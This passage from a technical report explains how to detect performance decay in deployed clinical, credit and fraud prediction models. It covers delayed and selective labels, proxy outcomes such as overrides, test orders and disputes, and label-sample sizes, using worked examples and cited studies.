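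Between 2016 and 2018, by contrast, Kolla and colleagues found no significant deterioration on any measure and no notable change in the inputs. A good model can evidently stay reliable for a few years, but this one then lost much of its PPV within a year.

### Finding the patients affected

An average can hide a severe problem in a small group. If a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, for instance, it may have fallen by 20 points for a tenth of patients and not at all for the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a method for finding such groups that two members of the CAN team helped develop.

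The user first chooses the smallest subgroup worth investigating and the largest acceptable loss of performance. SHIFT then runs two stages of tests:

1. It tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than the acceptable amount because of a change in its inputs, and separately whether any has because of a change in P(Y|X).
2. If so, it tests whether a change involving only one or a few variables could account for the loss. The variables that pass are candidates for an expert to check.

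SHIFT defines subgroups by their inputs alone, so it avoids the problem with outcome-based subgroups in the insurance scan. Its first stage only tests whether a badly affected subgroup exists, which takes less data than finding everywhere the model fails.

The second stage is less conclusive because a variable stays on the list unless the data rule it out, so a small sample may leave many variables that did not contribute to the problem. Singh and colleagues report that in tests on real data, SHIFT found understandable subgroups and suggested targeted corrections that worked. Like DISDE, SHIFT needs outcomes from both periods.

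### How common each form is

None of these studies measured how often P(Y|X) changes while the whole input distribution stays the same. Among large, documented failures, cases in which both change appear to be much more common. The CAN model and many of the insurance tasks affected in 2020 are probably examples, and both changed in most of the seven WhyShift comparisons highlighted above. DISDE attributed the whole drop to P(Y|X) in only one of the seven, the taxi rides, and even there the inputs could have changed without adding to the drop.

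Concept shift with completely stable inputs is probably uncommon in any one year, at least when it affects how well a model ranks patients. As a rough guide, fewer than 5% of tasks a year in the insurance scan before 2020 showed a shift of any kind that was large enough to count, and the inputs had probably changed in some of those. Changes that affect only calibration could be considerably more common, because the scan was not designed to find them.

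If 4.7% of tasks were affected each year and the years were independent, about one task in five would be affected at least once in five years. In reality, the risk is concentrated in events such as a new laboratory formula or a pandemic, which can affect many models at once. A hospital with fifty models can therefore expect long periods with few failures and occasional years in which several models fail together.

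These estimates come from census, traffic and health records. They may be far too low for fraud, where criminals adapt to the model.

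## Outcomes that arrive late or never

Researchers measured these changes in old records that already included the outcomes. Staff running a live model must wait for recent outcomes before making the same comparisons. The time between making a prediction and learning the true outcome, called verification latency, can be much longer than the time needed to collect enough cases.

If the latency is L days, and detecting a change takes n cases that arrive at a rate of r a day, then

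detection delay = L + n / r

Suppose a hospital flags 50 patients a week as likely to be readmitted within 90 days. On day 0, the model's PPV falls from 60% to 30%, so about 15 of the first week's flagged patients will be readmitted instead of 30. An alarm set to sound at 23 or fewer readmissions would detect a fall of this size 99% of the time, with a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks, so one week's patients are enough to detect the fall. But the last of those patients doesn't complete 90 days of follow-up until day 97. By then the hospital has flagged about 690 patients, and about 200 more of those flags were wrong than staff would have expected.

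A larger hospital gets its answer only a little sooner. If it flags 500 patients a week, it reaches 50 within a day and has its answer on about day 91. Size matters more for subtle changes. If detecting a change takes 1,000 flagged patients, the smaller hospital needs 230 days and the larger one 104.

*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which waiting for labels sometimes accounted for nearly all of the detection delay. Each stream had 100,000 cases and four changes, and the labels arrived 10,000 cases late. On one stream with sudden changes, a detector that tracks the model's recent errors typically raised exactly four alarms, each about 10,010 cases after a change. Another detector on the same stream had a typical delay of less than one case, but it raised about 2,450 alarms. A short delay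 is therefore useful only if the detector also raises few false alarms.

### How long outcomes take

Card companies learn about some frauds quickly because investigators phone cardholders about the riskiest payments, but for the rest they wait for customers to complain. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) gives one month as an example of this wait. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud, because disputes and investigations take time. For consumer credit it gives 12 to 36 months, the time a loan takes to reach the end of its term. Many defaults happen sooner, but a lender cannot be sure of full repayment until the last instalment.

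In medicine, the definition of the outcome often sets the minimum wait. It is 30 days for T-MACS, the chest-pain tool, and 90 days for the veterans' CAN model. Mental-health outcomes can take months or years, according to *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026). In that paper's simulation, a classifier's PPV fell from 78% to below 70% over about 33 days. An alarm based on PPV sounded soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, and several days later when they took a week. With a one-month or one-year delay, it did not sound before the simulation ended, though the one-year result was inevitable because no labels could arrive in that time.

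### Why the first labels mislead

Staff who don't want to wait 90 days may estimate PPV from the outcomes recorded so far. Suppose the hospital's PPV is still 60%, and half of all readmissions within 90 days happen in the first 30. Of 1,000 patients flagged 30 days ago, 300 have been readmitted, and the other 700 have no final outcome yet. If staff count only the patients with final outcomes, the PPV appears to be 100%. If they count the other 700 as not readmitted, it appears to be 30%, the same figure they would get after a full 90 days if the PPV had really halved.

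According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels merely make an estimate from the labelled cases out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. The readmission example does not meet this condition, because a patient can be recorded as readmitted on any day but can be confirmed as not readmitted only after day 90.

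One remedy is to compare cohorts after the same length of time. If 30% of both earlier and recent patients were readmitted by day 30, there is no sign of a change. Another is to correct for pending outcomes by dividing the readmission rate so far by the share of readmissions that normally occur by that point. The table applies this correction to cohorts of 1,000 flagged patients.

| Cohort | Age | Share of readmissions expected by then | Readmitted so far | Uncorrected PPV | Corrected PPV |
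|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 90 days | 100% | 600 | 60% | 60% |
| Middle | 60 days | 80% | 480 | 48% | 60% |
| Newest | 30 days | 50% | 300 | 30% | 60% |
| Newest, if risk has halved | 30 days | 50% | 150 | 15% | 30% |

The uncorrected PPV appears to fall steadily although nothing has changed. Any chart that includes immature cohorts will slope down like this at its right-hand edge. When patients have different lengths of follow-up, analysts can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from survival analysis. It builds up the event rate day by day, counting for each day of follow-up only the patients with at least that much follow-up.

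Comparing cohorts at 30 days gives the first reading on day 37 instead of day 97, but fewer outcomes have occurred by then. For a week's 50 patients, the hospital would compare about 15 readmissions with 7 or 8. An alarm set at nine or fewer readmissions would detect the change 79% of the time instead of 99%, with a similar rate of false alarms.

Both remedies assume that the timing of outcomes has not changed. Suppose a new discharge programme delays readmissions without preventing any, so that only a quarter of them happen in the first 30 days. The newest cohort would then have 150 readmissions at day 30 and a corrected PPV of 30%, although the true PPV would still be 60%. Staff should treat an early estimate as provisional and recalculate it when the cohort matures.

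The first outcomes to arrive may also come from unusual cases. Patients who die within days are often the most obviously ill, and a model probably gave many of them high scores, so its record on early deaths can look better than its record on all deaths. In fraud, customers are likely to notice a large, unfamiliar charge sooner than a small one. If criminals switch to small charges, fraud may appear to be falling in the early reports. Some of those charges may never be reported, and they will stay mislabeled however long one waits. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that card companies treat a payment as genuine by default once enough time has passed without a dispute.

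### When the decision removes the outcome

Some outcomes never arrive because of a decision the model helped to make. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A doctor who doesn't order a test may never learn that the patient was ill. Machine-learning researchers call the outcomes that are still observed "selective labels". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns diagnosing heart attacks and related conditions, notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem under the name "verification bias".

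In a hypothetical example, a lender's model accepts 8,000 of 10,000 applicants and refuses the other 2,000 because it predicts they would default. Many of those refused are self-employed, and their incomes then become steadier for reasons that do not appear on the application form.

| | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among 8,000 accepted (share who repay) | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy among 2,000 refused (share who would default) | 70% | 20% |
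| Accuracy among all applicants | 90% | 80% |
| Expected defaults if the lender accepts 40 of the refused at random | 28 | 8 |
| Result of lending to those 40 | $72,000 loss | $8,000 profit |

The lender's records show 95% accuracy throughout. The applications look the same as before, so an input monitor detects no change either. Even complete outcomes for all 8,000 loans would not reveal that the lender is now refusing 1,600 people who would repay.

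Accepting a small random share of the refused applicants would reveal the change, because 8 defaults among 40 loans would be very unlikely if the true rate were still 70%. The figures in the last row are based on an assumed loss of $3,000 per default and profit of $1,000 per repaid loan. If nothing has changed, the check costs the lender $72,000. If the default rate has fallen to 20%, lending to all 2,000 would earn about $400,000, so the check could quickly pay for itself. But the lender must still wait for the loans to mature, and defaulting can do lasting harm to borrowers who should not have received a loan.

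For the hospital, the hidden errors are missed illnesses. Suppose doctors test only the 1,000 patients whom a model flags, and the illness often goes unrecorded without a test. If the risk among the other 9,000 rises from 2% to 5.33%, as in Case B, another 300 people are ill, but the records may show few of them. Testing a random 300 of the 9,000 would find about 16 cases, compared with about 6 at the earlier 2% risk. This requires 300 more tests, and both the tests and false positives could cause harm. That may be acceptable for a blood test but not for an invasive procedure.

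*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing lending models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy for all applicants. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites a similar result for patients with and without recorded diagnoses. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which everyone the model accepts has a good outcome, so the observed data contain no errors, regardless of what would have happened to the people it rejected.

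#### Alternatives to random acceptance

An operator can sometimes obtain the missing label without reversing the decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only after acceptance. An untested patient is already either ill or not, so a later test may reveal which, whereas a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Blocked card payments are often closer to the first kind, because the bank can ask the cardholder whether they tried to make the payment. The answer can reveal that a card was stolen, but not that the cardholder was tricked into paying, because a deceived customer will truthfully say yes.

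Lenders have also tried reject inference, which uses the behavior of accepted applicants to estimate how similar refused applicants would have behaved. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption this requires in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. In the example above, reject inference would fail because nothing changed among the accepted applicants. The medical version is also harder because doctors decide whom to test partly from information the model lacks, so tested patients are probably sicker than untested patients with identical inputs.

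The same paper describes a 2017 method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses cases some decision-makers accept and others would reject. If one loan officer approves 90% of applicants and another approves 80% of a similar group, the first officer's extra loans give some evidence about people the second would refuse. This evidence disappears if a single model with a fixed cut-off replaces both officers.

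Expert judgement may be the only substitute for a missing outcome that no one can ethically create. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery outcome is ever observed. It evaluates the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and compares its predictions with experts' guesses for the rest. Using these guesses is better than leaving those patients out, but if the experts are as pessimistic as the model, the two will agree even when both are wrong.

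### Fast labels from fraud investigators

In card fraud detection, investigators quickly label only the payments that the model ranked as riskiest, while the labels that arrive later cover nearly all payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) included this "alert–feedback interaction" in their tests of fraud models in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*.

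The researchers used real payments by European cardholders. The 2013 data had about 160,000 payments a day, of which roughly 300 were fraudulent. Investigators could check 100 alerts a day, and all other labels arrived after seven days. The researchers retrained the models daily and measured alert precision, the share of those 100 payments that were fraudulent (PPV).

| How the model used the labels | Alert precision, 2013 | Alert precision, 2014 |
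|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both kinds pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| A separate model for each kind, with scores averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Pooling helped little because the late labels far outnumbered the investigators' labels. Separately trained models found about 13 more frauds a day in the 2013 data, with the same number of checks. In the 2017 follow-up, the researchers joined payments from non-consecutive months to create sudden changes. Precision, now measured by card, fell by 7.7% with the separate models and by 12.5% with late labels only. The seven-day delay in most of these tests is optimistic given the latencies above, although the later paper also tried 15 days.

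Investigators' labels are also useful for monitoring. In the earlier fraud example, PPV fell from 9% to 1.1% when criminals switched to ordinary-looking payments. If investigators checked 100 randomly chosen flagged payments each day, they would find about one fraud instead of nine, and the bank would notice within days. But these checks would not reveal that 900 frauds were now going through unflagged.

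However, a fall in alert precision can also mean there is less fraud to find. In the 2017 data, precision was low for every model in October 2014, when few cards were compromised, and peaked the following February, when many were. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues correct for this by dividing the precision by the best value possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 compromised ones, the precision is 40% but the corrected figure is 80%. The bank cannot make this correction straight away, because it learns the total of 50 only after the late labels arrive.

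Importance weighting did not correct the bias in the investigators' labels. It gives less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected, which here were the payments most likely to be fraudulent, and alert precision fell. The method worked in a separate test in which the researchers chose labelled payments at random from those above €500. Monitoring has a more basic problem, because payments that investigators never check have no labels to weight.

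Researchers disagree about whether investigators should also check some less suspicious payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this infeasible, because every such check replaces one that would probably find a fraud. Soemers, Brys and colleagues, in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, argue that a model needs some exploration to adapt when behaviour changes. Both seem to have a point. If investigators gave up five of their 100 daily checks, they would miss three or four frauds a day at a precision of 70%. If they used those five checks on payments chosen at random, they would expect to find less than one fraud a month, because only about one payment in 500 is fraudulent. Exploration is therefore worthwhile only if the bank chooses the extra payments by a better method than random selection.

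### Scoring and retraining models when labels are late

A bank that retrains its model every night can give the same payment a new score each day until its label arrives. The bank then has to decide which of those scores to evaluate. *Delayed labelling evaluation for data streams* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, 2020) proposes "continuous re-evaluation", which keeps all the predictions and measures how accuracy changes over the waiting period.

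*Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet) combines these results into one figure, using a weight α. If α is 1, every prediction counts equally, which suits arrival times at a bus stop. If α is 10, the first prediction counts ten times as much as the last one before the label arrives. This suits bankruptcy forecasts, where early warnings are more valuable. In a test on electricity prices, the most accurate final predictions came from a rule that repeated the latest label. A model can therefore score well just before the label arrives by using information that was not available when it made its first prediction. The first score is the one to evaluate if a bank used it to approve a payment.

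Late labels also make retraining less effective. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, continually retrained image classifiers on data that changed over time. On old yearbook portraits, accuracy was 97% with immediate labels, 92% with labels 10 steps late, and 63% with labels 100 steps late. On satellite images, whose content changed less, accuracy fell only from 63% to 56%. Twelve existing methods that also used the newest unlabelled images did no better than training on the late labels alone with the same computing budget.

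Botos and colleagues got better results by retraining on old labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones. This works when the relevant old cases can be identified from the new inputs. Under concept shift with stable inputs they can't, so the model would keep being retrained on old cases with outdated labels.

The same limit applies to monitors that mix late labels with other signals. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) combines six signals through a tailored vote. Two use late labels, and the other four depend only on the inputs and the model. When inputs are stable, only the two label-based signals can respond to concept shift, and an ordinary majority vote would overrule them. An operator who copies this design should let the label-based signals raise an alarm on their own.

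### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must do this monitoring, but the outcomes are often in the records of the bank or hospital using the system. Providers may therefore need agreements with their customers to receive those outcomes months after each prediction.

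US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* says that the guidance calls for checking a model's outputs against actual outcomes, but that neither SR 11-7 nor the EU AI Act specifies how to monitor a model while labels are missing. This slightly understates SR 11-7, which told banks to supplement tests of long-range forecasts with evaluations over shorter periods and early-warning measures. A bank's regulator may have revised that guidance since, so the current version is worth checking.

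In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request does not itself require anyone to monitor a device.

Whatever the rules require, operators can state in their own reports, beside each accuracy figure, when the model made the predictions and how many cases will never have an outcome. For example, if a hospital reports a PPV of 60% for 90-day readmissions on 1 December, the figure can cover only patients flagged by 2 September.

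## Early events that stand in for the outcome

A hospital may wait 90 days for a patient's true outcome, but other informative events happen sooner. A doctor may dismiss an alert within minutes or order a confirmatory test within hours, and a cardholder may question a payment within days. A proxy outcome, written S, is an event that staff can record before the true outcome and that is statistically associated with it.

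A proxy outcome S can reveal what an input monitor can't, because S is not calculated from the inputs X. Suppose two patients with identical records both get a sepsis flag. A doctor who sees that one of them is alert and eating lunch may dismiss that patient's flag, and the dismissal provides information about the true outcome Y that was not in the model's inputs.

Monitoring guides also use "proxy" more loosely. Naveed and colleagues include distances between input distributions and response times among the proxy metrics that teams rely on. Neither is a proxy outcome, and neither can detect a change in P(Y|X) when the inputs are stable.

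### How the proxy follows the risk

Every patient either has the outcome or doesn't. The chance of S for patients with inputs X is therefore an average over those two groups:

P(S|X) = Σ P(S|X,y) · P(y|X)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. If S occurs in a share a of patients who have the outcome and a share b of those who don't, this becomes

rate of S = b + (a − b) · risk

A change in risk therefore changes the rate of S, under two conditions:

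- **S depends on Y among patients with the same inputs.** If a and b are equal, the rate of S is the same whatever the risk.
- **That dependence is stable.** If a or b changes, the rate of S can move without any change in risk.

In Case A, the risk of sepsis among flagged patients falls from 60% to 30%. Suppose S occurs in 70% of the flagged patients who develop sepsis and 10% of those who don't. At launch, the rate of S is 0.7 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 46%. After the risk falls, it is 0.7 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 28%.

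The risk falls by 30 points but the rate of S falls by only 18, because using the proxy multiplies the change by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The number of cases needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this one through the proxy takes about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many cases as through the true outcome. With a weak proxy that occurs in 40% of true cases and 20% of false ones, it takes more than 20 times as many.

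A proxy can still be much faster. The hospital in the previous section flagged 50 patients a week and took 97 days to detect that the PPV of its readmission model had halved. With a proxy that had the 70% and 10% rates above and was complete within a week of discharge, it would need about 140 patients instead of 50, but it would detect the drop on about day 27.

### What can break the link

Someone who sees only S cannot check whether a and b have changed. The table shows how this can mislead a hospital about its flagged patients.

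| Situation | PPV | S among true cases | S among false alarms | Rate of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60% | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Case A | 30% | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| Busy staff record S less often | 60% | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| A treatment given after S halves the risk | 30% | 70% | 36% | 46% |

When busy staff record S less often, the rate falls just as it does in Case A, even though the model has not got worse.

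In the last row, S is a test that doctors order before they start a new treatment. The treatment prevents half of the sepsis cases, but doctors order as many tests as before. Many of the patients who avoid sepsis because of the treatment had the test and now count as false alarms, so the rate of S among false alarms rises to 36%. To detect a treatment's effect, the hospital needs a proxy that occurs after the treatment has had time to work, such as a transfer to intensive care.

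### What research on surrogate endpoints adds

Medical researchers have long tried to judge treatments by early measurements, called surrogate endpoints, instead of waiting for the final outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) credits Prentice with the standard criterion, from 1989, which requires that the treatment provide no further information about the outcome once the surrogate and the patient's starting characteristics are known. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome is therefore not enough. In monitoring, whatever changed between the old and new periods takes the place of the treatment. The new treatment in the table fails Prentice's criterion because it lowers the risk without affecting S.

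Athey and colleagues built on this criterion with the surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from several early events and is fitted to historical data. The index also needs comparability, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) defines as early and late outcomes having the same relationship in the training data as in the new data. In symbols, P(Y|S,X) must be stable.

The Case A calculation assumed instead that P(S|X,Y) was stable. When P(Y|X) changes, the two assumptions generally cannot both hold for an informative proxy, and they give different estimates of the PPV. At launch, 91% of flagged patients with S had sepsis, as did 33% of flagged patients without S. If those percentages still apply when the rate of S falls to 28%, the PPV is 0.28 × 91% + 0.72 × 33%, or about 50%. If S still occurs in 70% of flagged patients with sepsis and 10% of those without sepsis, the PPV is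 (28 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 30%.

The better assumption depends on how S comes about. A cardholder's dispute results from a fraud that has already happened, so P(S|X,Y) may be stable. A missed first payment is a step towards default, so P(Y|S,X) may be stable instead. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) gives an example of the second kind, in which a book's popularity changes but the chance that someone who downloads it will read it does not.

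*Delayed Bandits* (2023) proves a related result for programs that repeatedly choose among actions and learn the results late. If the link between early events and final results can change arbitrarily, observing the early events does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Observing them can help if the link is random with fixed probabilities and there are fewer kinds of early event than steps of delay.

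When the link between early events and the final outcome holds, early data can be very informative. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate how an intervention affected customers' revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of shorter tests outweighed the loss of reliability.

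These results are encouraging, but they come from experiments, which compare treated and untreated customers over the same period, so a busy season affects both groups. A monitor compares one period with another, so a seasonal effect can easily look like a change in the model's performance.

### Overrides and clinicians' feedback

SR 11-7, the US bank guidance from the previous section (FDIC, 2024), said a high rate of overrides often meant that a model needed revision. It also told banks to track how well the overrides performed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new guidance is not enforceable and drops the passage on overrides, but it still covers comparing model outputs with real outcomes.

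Evidence from hospitals gives little support for using a raw override rate. Kopanitsa tested whether acknowledgements and overrides of alerts were associated with worse calibration in two deployed systems. The standardised associations were −0.07 and −0.06, neither clearly different from zero, compared with −0.42 and −0.38 for missing inputs. But the study combined acknowledgements and overrides into one indicator, which could hide a link with overrides alone.

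*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* compared clinicians' feedback with later diagnoses. At one hospital, users left 134 comments on alerts about acute kidney injury and judged 37 of the alerts to be false alarms. Twenty of those 37 patients already had final diagnosis codes, and four of the 20 did have kidney injury, so users had dismissed some real cases. That 20% rate is about twice the rate among all patients there, but with only 20 patients, the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

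The link is weak partly because an override can mean many things. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, none of which means that the alert was wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies of alerts about prescriptions and similar orders. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate.

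Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency-department alert whose override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were. Staff may also tire of alerts over time. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

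Staff can also come to trust a model too much. Suppose doctors override 70% of false alarms and 10% of true ones. When PPV falls from 60% to 30%, the override rate should rise from 34% to 52%. But if doctors have begun to accept half of all alerts without checking them, the rate falls to 26%, and the model appears to have improved. If they accept every alert, there are no overrides to monitor.

An explicit judgement about the patient should be a better proxy for the outcome than a click that closes an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff recorded an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts from the TREWS sepsis warning system. They entered 73% within three hours. Sepsis was present in 38% of the evaluated alerts. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic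 sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Feedback on so few alerts could easily come from an unusual group of patients.

### Tests and treatment orders

Doctors who suspect a serious infection often order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. An order can reflect what they saw at the bedside, which makes it a promising proxy for sepsis. But some models already use such orders, directly or through other records. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that the Epic model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but 53% when evaluators used data from before the blood-culture order. If the order is already among the model's inputs, it adds no information beyond those inputs. It also adds nothing if hospital rules require a culture for every flagged patient, because the order then just repeats the flag.

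Test orders can change sharply while the outcome does not, as happened during a shortage of blood-culture bottles. In June 2024, a major manufacturer of the bottles warned of supply problems, and many US hospitals restricted blood cultures. *Rapid Diagnostic Stewardship and Blood Culture Use in a Pediatric Medical Center* examined 24,581 cultures at a children's hospital. Use of the test fell rapidly, but deaths from septic shock did not increase. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* likewise reports fewer cultures and no increase in sepsis-related mortality.

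During the shortage, a monitor that counted orders could have falsely indicated a fall in sepsis. Counting positive results would not have solved the problem. The share of cultures that were positive stayed stable at the children's hospital, so the number of positives must have fallen roughly in line with the number of tests.

Treatment orders are even harder to interpret because, as with TREWS, the treatment may prevent the outcome. Antibiotic orders may then rise while cases of septic shock fall.

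### Disputes, reviews and complaints

Card issuers send early fraud warnings about payments they suspect are fraudulent, often before the cardholder files a dispute. *How disputes work*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, says that about 40% of Visa and Mastercard warnings become fraud disputes if the merchant does not refund the payment. A warning is therefore informative but far from conclusive.

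The published share of warnings that become disputes has also changed. *What to do with a Stripe early fraud warning*, an article by Redo, which sells dispute services, quoted Stripe's figure as 80% in July 2026. The difference could reflect a new calculation rather than a change in behaviour, but a merchant still using the old figure would expect twice as many disputes as one using the new figure. Merchants that fully refund payments after a warning also can't use those payments to check the rate, because customers can no longer dispute them.

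Analysts must match early disputes to the payments they concern. In an example from Stripe's *Measuring disputes*, a business processes 1,000 payments and receives ten disputes in the same week, but only three of the disputes are about that week's payments. Dividing all ten disputes by 1,000 gives a rate of 1%, but most of those disputes concern older payments. Counting only the three gives 0.3%, which will rise over the next 120 days or so. As with readmissions, a fair comparison uses cases of the same age.

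The number of manual reviews should likewise be distinguished from the reviewers' decisions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* suggests monitoring the volume of manual reviews, but did not test this. According to Stripe's *Best practices for preventing fraud*, a payment enters the review queue because of its risk score or a rule the merchant wrote. If those rules use only the model's inputs, the size of the queue depends only on those inputs and cannot reveal concept shift while they are stable. The reviewers' decisions can reveal it if the reviewers learn something the inputs don't include, for example by phoning the customer. A new rule can still change which payments the reviewers see, so the merchant should compare decisions only among payments selected in the same way.

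Customer complaints cover cases that no model flagged, but they are a noisy signal. Stripe notes that banks often ask merchants about a payment because the cardholder does not recognise its description. A business could reduce such complaints by using a clearer name on card statements, even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. The content of complaints may be more useful than their number. Davis and colleagues point out that clinicians may notice a failing tool before performance monitors do, and staff can use a specific report to decide which cases to examine first.

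### Reading rates within score bands

In Case B, risk halves among flagged patients but rises among the others, and the total number of outcomes does not change. If a and b are the same in both groups, the total number of proxy events does not change either. The table again uses rates of 70% and 10%.

| Patients with S | At launch | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 1,000 flagged | 460 (46%) | 280 (28%) | 280 (28%) |
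| Among 9,000 unflagged | 1,008 (11.2%) | 1,008 (11.2%) | 1,188 (13.2%) |
| Total | 1,468 | 1,288 | 1,468 |

The hospital therefore has to calculate the rate of S separately for each band of scores. It also needs a proxy that can occur in every band, even without an alert, such as a test, dispute or complaint. Overrides occur only in response to alerts, so they could reveal the drop in PPV but could not distinguish Case A from Case B.

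The average of an early measure can even improve while the outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) illustrates this "surrogate paradox" with a subscription service. A change to the service greatly increases use among subscribers who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among those who were likely to. Average use rises, but more people cancel.

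Separate bands also help when the model starts to cover new people. Davis and colleagues monitored a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt using the number needed to screen, the number of flagged patients for each true case. The typical monthly figure rose from 19 to 136 when the hospital applied the model to a much broader population, but it was still 22 among the original kinds of patient. That example used true outcomes, but proxy results would need to be separated in the same way.

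Comparing bands can reveal some failures of the proxy itself. At launch, S is 4.1 times as common among flagged patients as among the others. If a shortage cuts testing by a third in both groups, the ratio stays at 4.1, whereas in Case A it falls to 2.5. But the ratio might also change without any change in risk, if doctors cut back mainly on tests for low-risk patients. Staff also can't tell from the ratio how widely risk has fallen, because halving risk in both groups would lower it to about 2.6, almost the same as in Case A. They should therefore look at both the rates and the ratio.

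### What a proxy alarm justifies

A proxy alarm is a good reason to fetch true labels. Suppose that each quarter there is a 2% chance that a model's PPV falls seriously, and a 6% chance that new staffing, rules or supplies move the proxy by as much as such a fall would. If the monitor detects both equally well, three out of four of these alarms will be unrelated to the model's accuracy.

The first step is to check whether the way staff record or produce S has changed. The next is to obtain true outcomes for recent cases in the affected score band, for example by having clinicians review patients' charts. If the outcome does not exist yet, as with 90-day readmission, staff can set a date for the check and start with the earliest affected cases.

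Kopanitsa goes further by allowing staff to adjust a threshold, recalibrate a model or suspend it before outcomes confirm the problem. This is reasonable when a delay could cause serious harm and the measure is easy to reverse, such as adding a human check to certain decisions. Replacing the model is harder to justify at this stage. A replacement trained on the proxy would learn which patients get tested or which alerts doctors dismiss, and its errors could then be hard to detect with the same proxy.

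True labels may also show that a smaller repair is enough. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) tested credit models on LendingClub loans from 2013 to 2016. The predicted probabilities stopped matching the recorded default rates, but the models still ranked borrowers about as well as before. Adjusting the baseline of the predictions removed most of the mismatch, although the researchers could not identify the cause of the mismatch from the public data.

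The hospital can also use the labels from such a check to measure a and b again. If S now occurs in 40% of true cases instead of 70%, that drop explains the alarm, and the hospital must recalibrate the proxy before relying on it again.

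## How many labelled cases make the change detectable

To audit a model, staff choose recent cases by a known random rule, find their true outcomes, and count how many of the model's decisions were wrong. If every recent case is equally likely to be chosen, the share of wrong decisions among n sampled cases is an unbiased estimate of the model's current error rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n).

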